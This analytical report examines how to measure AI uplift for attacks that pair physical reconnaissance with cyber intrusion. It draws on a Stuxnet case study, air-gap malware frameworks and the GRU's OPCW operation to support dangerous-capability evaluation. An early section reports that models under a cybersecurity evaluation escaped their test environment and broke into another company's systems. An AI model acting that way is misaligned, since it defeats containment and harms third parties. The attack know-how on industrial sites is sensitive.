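# Evaluating AI uplift for attacks that combine physical reconnaissance with cyber intrusion

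## What a combined physical and cyber attack is, and what uplift means

In a combined physical and cyber attack, the attackers use both computer intrusion and physical means, such as watching or entering a site, and each part depends on the other. Specialists in nuclear security call this a blended attack. The idea matters most at places like power stations and enrichment plants, where operators may keep the most important computers disconnected from all outside networks. Besides skill with software, attackers there need to know what equipment is in the building, who works on it and how data reaches it.

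AI companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. These tests should help estimate uplift, which is the change in what a given person or group can achieve with an AI system compared with the tools they already had. For a combined attack, an estimate of uplift has to cover the physical work as well as the cyber intrusion.

### Isolated computers and the machines behind them

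An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) specifies that the two systems have no physical connection and no automated logical connection. Data crosses only by hand, such as when a person carries a disk from one computer to the other.

The definition therefore includes a person. Data still moves across an air gap, because somebody has to bring in software updates and take out records, but a particular person now carries out each transfer at a particular place. Information about staff and premises is therefore also information about how data enters and leaves the network.

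Isolation enforced by software is weaker than an air gap. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. By Shirey's definition, that environment was not air-gapped, because software inside it could reach the internet on its own.

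The computers that matter at an industrial site are mostly operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes building automation, transport systems and door access systems. A typical OT system works in a loop. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and calculates a correction, which an actuator (such as a valve, breaker or motor) carries out. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

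In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls machinery in a repeating cycle. Its owner can program it for logic, timing, counting and arithmetic, and in smaller installations it may run a process with very little human involvement. A PLC program's physical effect depends on the equipment wired to the controller. The same instruction may open a valve in one plant and do nothing in another, which is one reason an attacker who understands PLCs in general may still know too little about a given site.

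Fewer OT systems are isolated than in the past. According to NIST, early OT was separate from other networks and used its own protocols and specialised hardware. Operators have since connected it to business systems, allowed remote access and moved to standard computers. For many sites, this makes the physical part of an attack less necessary. But NIST also warns that wireless networking raises the risk from adversaries who are near a site but don't have access to its equipment, so being nearby can be more useful to an attacker than it was.

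NIST recommends that the team defending an OT system include, at a minimum, IT staff, a control engineer, a control system operator, a network security expert, a manager and somebody from the physical security department. An attacker does not need all of that expertise, but if defence takes so many kinds of knowledge, a serious attack probably takes several of them, and few small groups have them all.

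### Three kinds of attack that are easy to confuse

Physical reconnaissance means learning about a site, its people and its equipment from images, maps or sensors, or by being nearby. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues security guidance to governments and nuclear operators, treats such information as something to protect. Its 2021 publication *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* notes that people planning a malicious act might benefit from sensitive information about the material, the facility or its security measures.

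The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, another guide from the same year, formally defines a "blended attack" as a "malicious act involving the coordinated use of cyber-attack and physical attack." According to the guide, a cyber-attack can proceed through direct physical access, electronic access or both, and an adversary may act alone or with an insider, who may not know whom they are helping.

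Read strictly, the definition excludes attacks whose only physical part is reconnaissance, such as studying photographs of a plant or walking past its fence. Yet if an intrusion into the plant's computers could not work without what was learned this way, the physical and cyber parts depend on each other just as much as in a case with a broken lock. The wider sense of the term includes this case, because it covers any attack that uses physical and cyber means together with each depending on the other. It is also the more useful sense for judging AI models, since a model can help to interpret a picture far more easily than it can physically enter a site.

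The following chapters cover physical scouting done to support a cyber intrusion. The attacker's target is a computer, and learning about the site is a way to reach it.

In the reverse case, hacking supports a physical attack. The attackers want to get people into a site or material out of it, and the intrusion weakens the alarms, cameras or locks that stand in the way. *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments* (Snell and Rivers, 2015), from Sandia National Laboratories and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "blended attack" in this sense. It covers only attacks on physical protection systems and expressly excludes attacks on the instruments and controls that run a plant, so it is not evidence about sabotage through a PLC.

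A purely remote attack with physical effects needs no scouts or intruders on the ground. The attackers reach an OT system over a network and cause physical damage through the programs that control its machinery. News reports often call such events "cyber-physical", so they are easily confused with blended attacks. Chatham House, the London policy institute, dates Stuxnet, the worm used against Iran, to 2010 and considers it extraordinary for the damage it caused. Stuxnet can look like a purely remote attack, but its makers may have relied on people on the ground for what they knew about the target.

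What a test has to contain depends on the type of attack. A test on a simulated network may capture most of a purely remote attack. When hacking supports a physical strike, the test has to measure whether guards and alarms still stop the people at the fence. When physical scouting supports a cyber intrusion, a test that gives the model the site information in advance leaves out the scouting, which is half of the problem.

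### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a given actor succeeds with the tools they already had, and *p*₁ the chance that the same actor succeeds with the AI system added. Uplift can be expressed as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points, or as the ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀.

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers estimate the chances of success with and without AI from groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that use randomised controlled trials or similar methods to measure how AI access affects human performance. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports one such study, a trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, about half with AI tools and half without.

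The two measures can point in opposite directions. Take two invented groups:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Skilled attackers | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

AI helps the beginners twice as much when uplift is measured as a ratio, but it helps the skilled attackers ten times as much when uplift is measured as a difference. In a hundred attempts by each group, AI would add two successes among the beginners and twenty among the skilled. Neither measure accounts for the number of attempts, which has to be multiplied by the difference to get the expected number of added successes. There may be many more beginners than skilled attackers. If 5,000 beginners and 50 skilled attackers each make one attempt, the expected number of added successes is 100 among the beginners and 10 among the skilled.

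The ratio is also undefined when *p*₀ is zero, which can happen when beginners face a hard task. Small differences take large trials to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, a trial needs about 95 people per group to detect a rise from 40% to 60%, and more than 750 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. The RAND trial had fewer than 80 per group, though giving each person several challenges yields more information per person. A trial could therefore find "no significant uplift" among beginners even if AI had tripled their success rate.

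A large uplift ratio can accompany a low success rate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about a trial of novices working on computer-based biology tasks, gives both the headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, and the underlying rates, 5% without AI and 17% with it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and most attempts with AI still failed. The rates give a ratio of about 3.4. Rounding can't explain the gap between that and 4.16, so the headline figure must rest on some further calculation.

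Some studies compare odds rather than chances. The odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If their chance without the model had been 10%, it would have risen to about 34%. If it had been 50%, it would have risen to about 82%, which is well short of double. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of chances when success is rare, but it makes the gain look larger when success is common.

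### Why the same model helps one attacker more than another

All these formulas refer to a given actor, and Musheno's CSIS primer uses a metaphor of gates and ladders to show why they must. A gate is the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how severe it would be. The ladder is made up of the actor's expertise, money, equipment, access and personnel. Nearly every actor already has some rungs. AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or working through failures, but there are some that no model can supply. In one of the primer's examples, a model may explain uranium enrichment but cannot provide the centrifuges.

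For an attack on an isolated plant, a single uplift figure would hide large differences between attackers. A capable criminal group may write good intrusion software but know nothing about industrial control. An employee with a grievance knows the building and its routines but may be unable to program, so help with software might add a great deal, while help with reading site images would add almost nothing. A state with its own engineers and intelligence service may mainly gain speed.

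CSIS lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should measure:

1. which harm is in question, and at what point it counts as done;
2. who the actor is, and which rungs they start with;
3. which bottleneck the model eases or takes away;
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable, better hidden or less demanding of skill the attack becomes;
5. where people must still step in, and which physical limits still hold;
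6. whether defenders could gain from the same ability.

The bottleneck, the step that most limits whether the whole attack succeeds, deserves the most attention. Even substantial help with any other step may change the outcome very little. CSIS's biology example supports this. The 4.7-fold gain was in written protocols, but a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work.

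The ladder is limited as a measuring instrument because it has no units and implies that each rung adds a fixed amount, whatever other rungs are present. In a blended attack, the value of one rung may depend on the others. Knowledge of a site's equipment and access to its network are each of little use to an attacker without the other.

### What a test of each half can see

Most tests of cyber skill take one of two forms. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise, which the player solves by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators can test a multi-step intrusion. Tests for industrial equipment can also use hardware in the loop, in which real controllers run a simulated physical process. For example, a programmable logic controller (PLC) might command a turbine that exists only in software, so nobody gets hurt when the turbine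 fails.

The relevant system for the physical side of an attack is usually a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. Evaluators can ask it where a photograph was taken or what a piece of equipment is. Organisations also test their real sites with red teams, people authorised to attack a site to find out whether its defences work.

Evaluators examined the physical and cyber halves of an attack separately before the current AI models existed. Snell and Rivers found in 2015 that cyber evaluations of nuclear sites typically covered components of the physical protection system rather than the whole, and that the field needed a more systematic way to fit cyber scenarios into physical ones. Red teams could combine the two, but the results depended on the participants' ingenuity.

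Testing reconnaissance and intrusion separately might understate the uplift from an AI system that helps with both. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of learning what it needs about a site and, if it does, a 10% chance of succeeding with the intrusion. Its overall chance is 1%. An AI system that raises only one of these chances to 30% lifts the overall chance to 3%, a gain of 2 points. A system that raises both to 30% lifts it to 9%, a gain of 8 points. The two separate gains add up to only 4 points. The other 4 are the interaction effect, the part of the joint gain that exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

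Uplift expressed as a ratio multiplies, so threefold uplift on each half of the attack unsurprisingly gives ninefold uplift on the whole. An evaluator who had measured both halves on the same actor could therefore multiply the results to get the combined uplift, provided that help with one half did not change how much the model helped with the other. Whether this condition holds for real models and attackers is an empirical question, as is whether anyone has measured both halves on the same actor. Another question is whether separate tests of each half would detect a model that helped with both.

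## Stuxnet: what the attackers had to know and where it came from

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Its makers built it to damage the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, where the control computers were not connected to the internet. The press calls the campaign Operation Olympic Games and attributes it to the United States and Israel. Neither country has acknowledged a part in it, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. Public knowledge of the campaign comes from engineers who took the program apart, nuclear inspectors' figures, and journalists with sources in intelligence services.

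### The target and the timeline

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Pipes join the machines into groups called cascades. At the time of the attack, each cascade at Natanz held 164 IR-1 centrifuges. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a consultant on industrial control security, traced the IR-1 to a European design of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, and Langner thinks it compensated by building machines faster than they broke. Iran also added an unusual digital protection system that shut off failing machines while the rest of the cascade kept running.

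The journalist Kim Zetter (2025) told a US House subcommittee hearing, *Fully Operational*, that Stuxnet first infected Natanz in late 2007. That same year, somebody sent a copy to a website that checks files for malware. No antivirus company understood it at the time, and Langner says they took six years to identify it. This early version tampered with the gas pressure in the centrifuges. In 2009 the attackers turned to a second version, which tampered with rotor speed, and a Belarusian antivirus company came across it in June 2010.

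The security company Symantec then published the most detailed study of the software, *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, that the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010.

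Narrowing down the target took knowledge of centrifuges as well as of the software. The summary of the Symantec dossier describes the target only as an industrial control system, probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noticed that a motor speed in the code was the normal speed of the IR-1 centrifuge, which an official had told their institute in 2008. The highest speed in the code was close to the maximum an IR-1 rotor can withstand.

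### How many centrifuges it broke

Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They based this on quarterly reports from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plant. The February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, a total of 1,804 machines.

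IR-1 centrifuges also broke down without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA estimated that up to 10% failed each year, which for a plant of that size means at most about 220 in three months. If Iran lost 1,000 in a single winter, that was far more than usual. But Albright and colleagues could not rule out a bad batch of parts as the cause, or confirm that the plant used the makes of motor power supply that the code checked for. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below the machines' design capacity.

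Langner is more doubtful about the count. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet reached, and he accepts that any trouble at the plant in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He still estimated that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years. *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, an article by Bob in The Jerusalem Post, puts the loss at around 2,000 centrifuges, twice the institute's figure. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president at the time, admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

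Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out slowly and leave Iran's engineers doubting their own competence. They probably never aimed to destroy the whole plant, since Iran could have recovered from a single wave of destruction. By Langner's figures, it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010. If he is right, the attackers needed to know more than they would have for simple destruction, because the damage had to look like bad luck to people who ran the plant every day.

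### Five kinds of knowledge

Stuxnet's attackers needed five things: the layout of the plant, the models of its equipment, an understanding of how its process behaved, a way in, and a way to rehearse the attack. Published accounts suggest a source for each, but some of these suggestions are based on reporting and others are guesses.

Falliere and colleagues reasoned that, to learn the plant's layout, the attackers must have begun with its design documents, since engineers configure the controllers differently at every site. An insider might have stolen the documents, or earlier malware might have retrieved them. The Symantec team labelled this whole scenario speculation. Eight years later, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, identified a source, an Iranian engineer whom the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had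 recruited. Security Affairs' *The role of a secret Dutch mole in the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack* quotes the passage in which four intelligence sources say that the engineer's data helped American developers fit their code to the systems at Natanz.

The attackers also knew which equipment the plant used. Zetter told the subcommittee that Stuxnet did its damage only where it found particular models in particular numbers. If Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about the plant that the IAEA's inspectors lacked. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran had not declared the type or source of its motor power supplies, and it had never let inspectors see enough of the control equipment to identify the controllers.

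One possible source is the trade in parts. Iran obtained controllers of this general type in 2002 or 2003, and Bob reports that the Dutch were unusually well placed to learn what Iran was trying to buy in Europe. But none of these accounts connects a particular purchase to the code.

The attackers needed to know more than the equipment itself to predict what would happen when it malfunctioned. Zetter told the subcommittee that they had to understand the centrifuges' materials, the uranium gas and the enrichment process. Specialists had long known some of this, including that the rotors were fragile. That knowledge did not extend to the protection system, because Iran had improvised much of it. The early version of Stuxnet dealt with that system in such detail that Langner suggested its makers had a very well-informed source.

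Langner doubts that anybody could have learned all this from the plant's network traffic and computers. Somebody had already sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with doctored equipment, and he suspects that the same pool of American counter-proliferation experts contributed to Stuxnet. He infers this from who had the expertise and offers no direct evidence of who took part.

In nearly every account, a person carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Falliere and colleagues suggested that an insider or a contractor did so, knowingly or not. Albright and colleagues thought that staff at the plant could have brought it in without realising it. Langner concluded that somebody must have brought in the earliest version by hand, and that the later one arrived with contractors, who were allowed into the plant but were less careful about security than its staff. These suggestions can all be true, because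 the attackers infected Iranian organisations more than once over several years.

The Symantec team thought the attackers needed a copy of the plant's controllers and attached devices to rehearse the attack. Langner went much further, concluding that the tests must have used a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas, because centrifuges filled with gas react quite differently from empty ones. He considers such testing beyond the reach of organised crime and terrorists.

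Zetter agreed with him on the main point. She told the subcommittee that the attackers built a makeshift cascade from centrifuges of the same material and design as Iran's, and tested how the attack affected the machines and enrichment. She did not say in her testimony how she knew this.

### The reported insider

According to Zetter and Modderkolk, the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD's engineer posed as a mechanic from a front company, collected information at Natanz and later delivered Stuxnet there. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* reports that he may have infected the plant's systems himself, or he may have infected the computer of an engineer there who then unknowingly infected them.

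In January 2024, Huib Modderkolk published a different version in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The table compares the two versions. It relies on summaries of Modderkolk's version by Iran International, DutchNews (*Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, 2024), Cyber Daily and the trade magazine Computable.

| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| The insider | An unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
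| Recruitment by the AIVD | By 2004 | 2005 |
| Reason to be in Iran | A job as a mechanic with a front company | Real business in Iran, and a wife with family there |
| What carried the program | A USB drive | A water pump |
| What he supplied | Data about the plant, then access | Access, probably without knowing the details |

The two accounts differ on the man's role as well as his name. In the 2019 account, an Iranian engineer supplied both plant data and a way in. The later account describes a courier who did not understand what he was delivering, which explains the way in but not who supplied the data. There may have been two people, or the 2019 account may have misdescribed one. Modderkolk worked on both stories, so the second is a correction by one of the original reporters, not independent confirmation.

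Langner rejected the new account of how Stuxnet was delivered, saying, "A water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet" (SystemTek, 2024). Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, acknowledged speaking to de Volkskrant but would not confirm that a pump was used, because the information was still classified. Cyber Daily suggests that there were probably several phases of infection, so the attackers could have used both the pump and the USB drive.

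Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009. SystemTek says he died two weeks after the attack, which would put the delivery around the start of 2009. Computable says he died two years after it, which fits an attack in 2007 and roughly agrees with Zetter's date for the first infection.

Some support for a Dutch role predates public knowledge of Stuxnet. In late August 2008, the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry and had recently recalled an agent. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) reproduced the passage that September. Later accounts of Stuxnet could not have influenced the report, so it is decent evidence that the Dutch were active in Iran, but it does not establish how Stuxnet reached Natanz.

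The Dutch state has added little to the public account. According to DutchNews, De Volkskrant wrote that neither the government of the day nor the parliamentary committee that receives intelligence briefings knew that a Dutch citizen had spread the virus. The committee, part of the lower house (Tweede Kamer), met two ministers about the reports on 18 January 2024. In its record of the meeting, it referred to the AIVD's "alleged" involvement and wrote that its members saw no reason to ask anything further.

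### What Langner found in press photographs

Langner found that Iran had published much of the design of Natanz, which he had assumed was top secret when he began his research. Photographers accompanied Ahmadinejad on an official tour of the plant in 2008, and Iranian television broadcast film from the halls and control rooms. Langner's team went through the film frame by frame.

The operators' screens were the most informative part, because engineers usually arrange such displays to resemble the plant. On one screen, each centrifuge appeared as a green dot if it was running and a grey dot if the protection system had shut it off. A press photograph from the 2008 tour shows two grey dots. Langner inferred from this that breakdowns were routine and that a cascade could continue without the broken machines. This helped explain the early version of Stuxnet, which interfered with the protection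 system that allowed cascades to keep running.

Other details connected the pictures to the software more directly. Certain pressure sensors had the same numbers at the plant as in the code. The position and spacing of objects on top of the cascades matched the valves drawn on the screens, so Langner could tentatively identify those objects. In 2011 he published a screenshot with red lines he had added to mark the stages of a cascade, and similar lines later appeared on Iran's own screens.

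This took expertise in control engineering. Nuclear scientists had done most of the earlier research on Iranian enrichment, and Langner suspects they overlooked the screens because they lacked that expertise. He also looked through the footage for a monitoring product that the later version of Stuxnet might have used at Natanz, but even he never found it.

He also had the finished code, so he knew what to look for. The attackers had to work in the other direction, from the plant to the code. They can't have started from these particular pictures either, because the dated images of the plant in his paper run from 2008 to 2012 and the first version of Stuxnet was already in circulation in 2007. His work is good evidence that ordinary photographs can contain information that an attacker on such a plant would need, but it doesn't show how far somebody could get with photographs alone.

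### Where the effort went

Langner thinks Stuxnet needed a state's resources especially for gathering intelligence and getting in, and "most of all for testing". By comparison, the Symantec team guessed that the software took five to ten core developers about six months, or two and a half to five person-years, not counting managers and quality testers.

One of de Volkskrant's sources said that Hayden had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion. If each developer cost a million dollars a year, which is a generous assumption, the core programming would have cost at most $5 million, or half a percent of the lower figure. Neither estimate is very reliable. The $5 million depends on speculation by Falliere and colleagues, mostly about the later version, and Hayden's estimate is second-hand. Two prominent malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, have expressed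 doubts about Hayden's estimate, according to a report carried by cur.at.

Langner also estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, which fits this picture less well because hiding it was partly a programming job. But hiding it also required site knowledge and rehearsal. To fool people who watched the process all day, the attackers had to know what a normal day looked like and then test whether the damage would pass for ordinary wear.

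Capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks leave out most of this. The player starts with the target within reach and can usually try again after a mistake without consequences. According to the 2019 account, Stuxnet's makers took about three years to get within reach of their target, from the request to the Dutch in 2004 to the delivery in 2007. Software exercises can measure programming and intrusion skill, but they don't show who could learn enough about the site, gain access and rehearse the attack, or whether an AI model would help them.

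Stuxnet also complicates multiplying the chances of success on the two halves, which assumes that an attacker who fails at one half fails altogether. Somebody had to install the early version by hand, whereas the later one could spread by itself. Langner reads the change as a sign that the attackers may have lost their direct route to the people with access and used more elaborate software to make up for it. But the new version behaved strangely enough for an antivirus company to discover it. Cyber skill could apparently replace some physical access, so a model that improved only the cyber half might help more than the multiplication suggests.

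### Whether one state operation is a good guide

Stuxnet may be a misleading standard for judging other attackers. Zetter, who wrote a book about it, told the subcommittee that attacks on critical infrastructure can cause damage without Stuxnet's precision or sophistication. She judged that Iran could not carry out a similar attack on the United States but would not need to, because many American systems are connected directly to the internet and poorly protected.

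Langner similarly argued in 2013 that the makers of Stuxnet chose to disguise the damage and spare other plants, and that an attacker who did not care about either could save much of the expense. Site knowledge may also be easier to get elsewhere. Natanz was a secret plant with improvised equipment, whereas power stations and chemical plants mostly use standard control systems from a few vendors, so what an engineer learns at one largely applies to the next.

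Attack software has also become less specific. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the same hearing that Stuxnet could harm only one target. He contrasted it with Pipedream, a set of tools discovered in 2022 and designed for reuse across many industries.

These are good reasons not to treat Stuxnet's costs as the minimum for any attack on industrial equipment, but they apply best to connected plants with standard equipment. Somebody still has to get the program across the air gap at an isolated plant, or find out what equipment is there at an unusual one. Many experts also predicted a run of imitations after 2010, but Zetter dates the first attacks on Stuxnet's level to 2015 and 2016.

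A single case can also mislead in the other direction. The public knows about Stuxnet because its later version spread far beyond Natanz. An operation that stayed hidden, or failed before reaching its target, would have left much less to study and might have needed quite a different mix of skills.

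## Other intrusions into guarded or isolated networks

Attackers have put software onto isolated computers many times besides Stuxnet, nearly always to steal information rather than to break machinery. The public record of operations that pair physical scouting with hacking is thin. AI models first appeared in the record of attacks near industrial equipment in 2026, but they did not help anyone scout a site in person or cross an air gap in any of the best-documented cases.

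### Seventeen sets of tools for crossing air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over about 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. ESET included only frameworks that gave their makers a hidden way to get data out of the isolated computers, so the count leaves out software that got inside but never communicated.

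ESET was confident that every framework came from an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled, patient group that usually works for a state. It was often harder to identify which group. SecurityWeek's list of firm attributions includes DarkHotel for two frameworks, but researchers disagree about whether a group called Turla made another, Agent.BTZ. Three other frameworks appear only in the leaked Vault 7 documents, and ESET never found copies to examine.

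All of the frameworks were Windows espionage tools that used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. ESET mentions sabotage functions in at least one. Stuxnet, which was built for sabotage, therefore doesn't show what such tools are usually for, though it is fairly typical in who built it.

With most of the frameworks ESET examined, the attackers worked remotely and relied on other people who were already carrying drives between connected and isolated computers. In rarer cases, all the evidence pointed to an operator or collaborator on site. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021), an item in a security news digest, lists Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples of these rarer cases.

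Only the rarer arrangement, with a person on site, clearly combines physical reconnaissance with cyber intrusion, and even there the evidence is indirect. ESET inferred the person's presence from the way the tools worked, so little is known about what that person learned about the building or its staff. In the remote cases, the attackers may have needed to know very little about the site because staff carried out the physical steps for them through their usual habits.

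About half of the frameworks could send data out but could not receive new instructions. The makers of these frameworks had to decide in advance what the program should look for, and could not correct a mistake once it was inside the network.

ESET's count is also a minimum, because security companies find new malware largely through reports their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

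ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that sought confidential data from a government organisation in the European Union. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a surveillance campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, the campaign used removable media to carry commands and data to and from the isolated machines.

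If a third-hand account is right, a Japanese case shows how far an infection can spread behind an air gap. *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (BenLurkin, 2026), a forum post, reproduces part of a Newsweek story about a report in the newspaper Nikkei. The army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, and six of them carried malware that investigators had previously linked to a Chinese group. Nobody noticed until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. By then the drives had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The case shows that the army failed to check the drives properly, but not that anybody had scouted its premises or that secrets left the network.

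Laboratory researchers have demonstrated many covert signals that could carry data from an isolated computer without a USB drive, but all of this work assumes that the attacker already controls the computer. Guri (2018), a leading researcher in the field, stated this assumption explicitly, and it also holds for the method that *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) described in October 2026. ESET knew of alleged sightings in real attacks but of no publicly analysed and disclosed case. A model's skill with such signals would therefore be weak evidence about its usefulness in the kinds of intrusion that have happened.

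### The team outside the OPCW

In a close-access operation, hackers travel to the target's location. The best-documented attempt was against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that polices the ban on those weapons, in The Hague in April 2018. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* reports that Dutch military intelligence stopped it on 13 April with help from the AIVD and British services. The Dutch government briefed the OPCW's director-general that October, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018).

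The operation included physical reconnaissance. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, the head of Dutch military intelligence said four Russians had hired a car on 11 April and scouted the area around the building. They stayed at the hotel next door and took photographs. Dutch officers watched them throughout.

American prosecutors charged the four, along with three colleagues, as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, a summary of the indictment, adds that the team left its equipment in the boot of the hired car, parked beside the OPCW's grounds. The men had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing the nerve agent from a poisoning in Britain.

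The charges are unproven, and Russia rejects them. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit a routine trip, according to NL Times' *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says* (2018). That is hard to believe, because data on the abandoned equipment matched a hotel network in Lausanne on the dates in September 2016 when prosecutors allege the same unit broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there.

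Prosecutors also said that the GRU's hackers tried from Russia first, and that a team travelled if they failed to capture a login or if the captured accounts did not reach the information they wanted. Once the travellers had access, they handed it to colleagues in Russia, who got into the Canadian organisation's own network after the Lausanne intrusion. Much of the physical work therefore consisted of getting near the right official at the right time, and none of it involved an air gap.

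This changes how uplift is calculated. An attack on an isolated plant succeeds only if both parts do, but the GRU could get in by either of two routes. If the remote route works with probability *r*, the close-access route works with probability *c*, and the two are independent, the overall probability of success is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). The probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Remote route | Close-access route | Overall chance | Gain |
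|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 10% | 19% | |
| AI helps with one route | 30% | 10% | 37% | 18 points |
| AI helps with both | 30% | 30% | 51% | 32 points |

The two separate gains add up to 36 points, so the interaction effect is −4 points. Separate tests would slightly overstate the joint gain here, but they understate it when both halves of the attack have to succeed. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since an organisation that guards its accounts well may also guard its wireless network well. An evaluator still has to know whether the two kinds of help are substitutes or complements at a given target before combining the results of separate tests. An air gap tends to make them complements because it closes the purely remote route.

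Some attackers need no scouting trip because their person on site already works there. In December 2025, French prosecutors said counterintelligence officers were investigating a suspected plot to gain remote control of computer systems on an international passenger ferry. Euronews (2025) reported that the authorities were holding a Latvian crew member on charges of acting for an unidentified foreign power. If the charges are correct, the crew member's job was the attackers' main means of physical access.

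### Cameras that did the scouting

GRU Unit 26165, which used physical presence to support a computer intrusion in the OPCW case, later used computer intrusion to see physical places. Agencies from 11 countries described this later campaign in *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a publication of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

The unit was spying on companies that moved aid to Ukraine. It sought shipping details such as routes, train numbers and cargo contents, and from as early as March 2022 it also targeted internet-connected cameras. The agencies judged that it "likely" used private cameras near border crossings, military installations and railway stations to track supplies entering the country. It also used municipal traffic cameras.

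In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine and 9.9% in Romania, with most of the rest in Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. These figures don't show how many cameras the unit managed to watch, or for how long.

The hacking is less clearly linked to physical attack than to tracking. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV (2025), which co-signed the advisory, wrote that the unit was "possibly" trying to enable sabotage and military strikes, but it did not tie the cameras to a particular strike. The case is good evidence that a state used hacking for large-scale reconnaissance, but weaker evidence that the reconnaissance helped anyone carry out sabotage or a strike.

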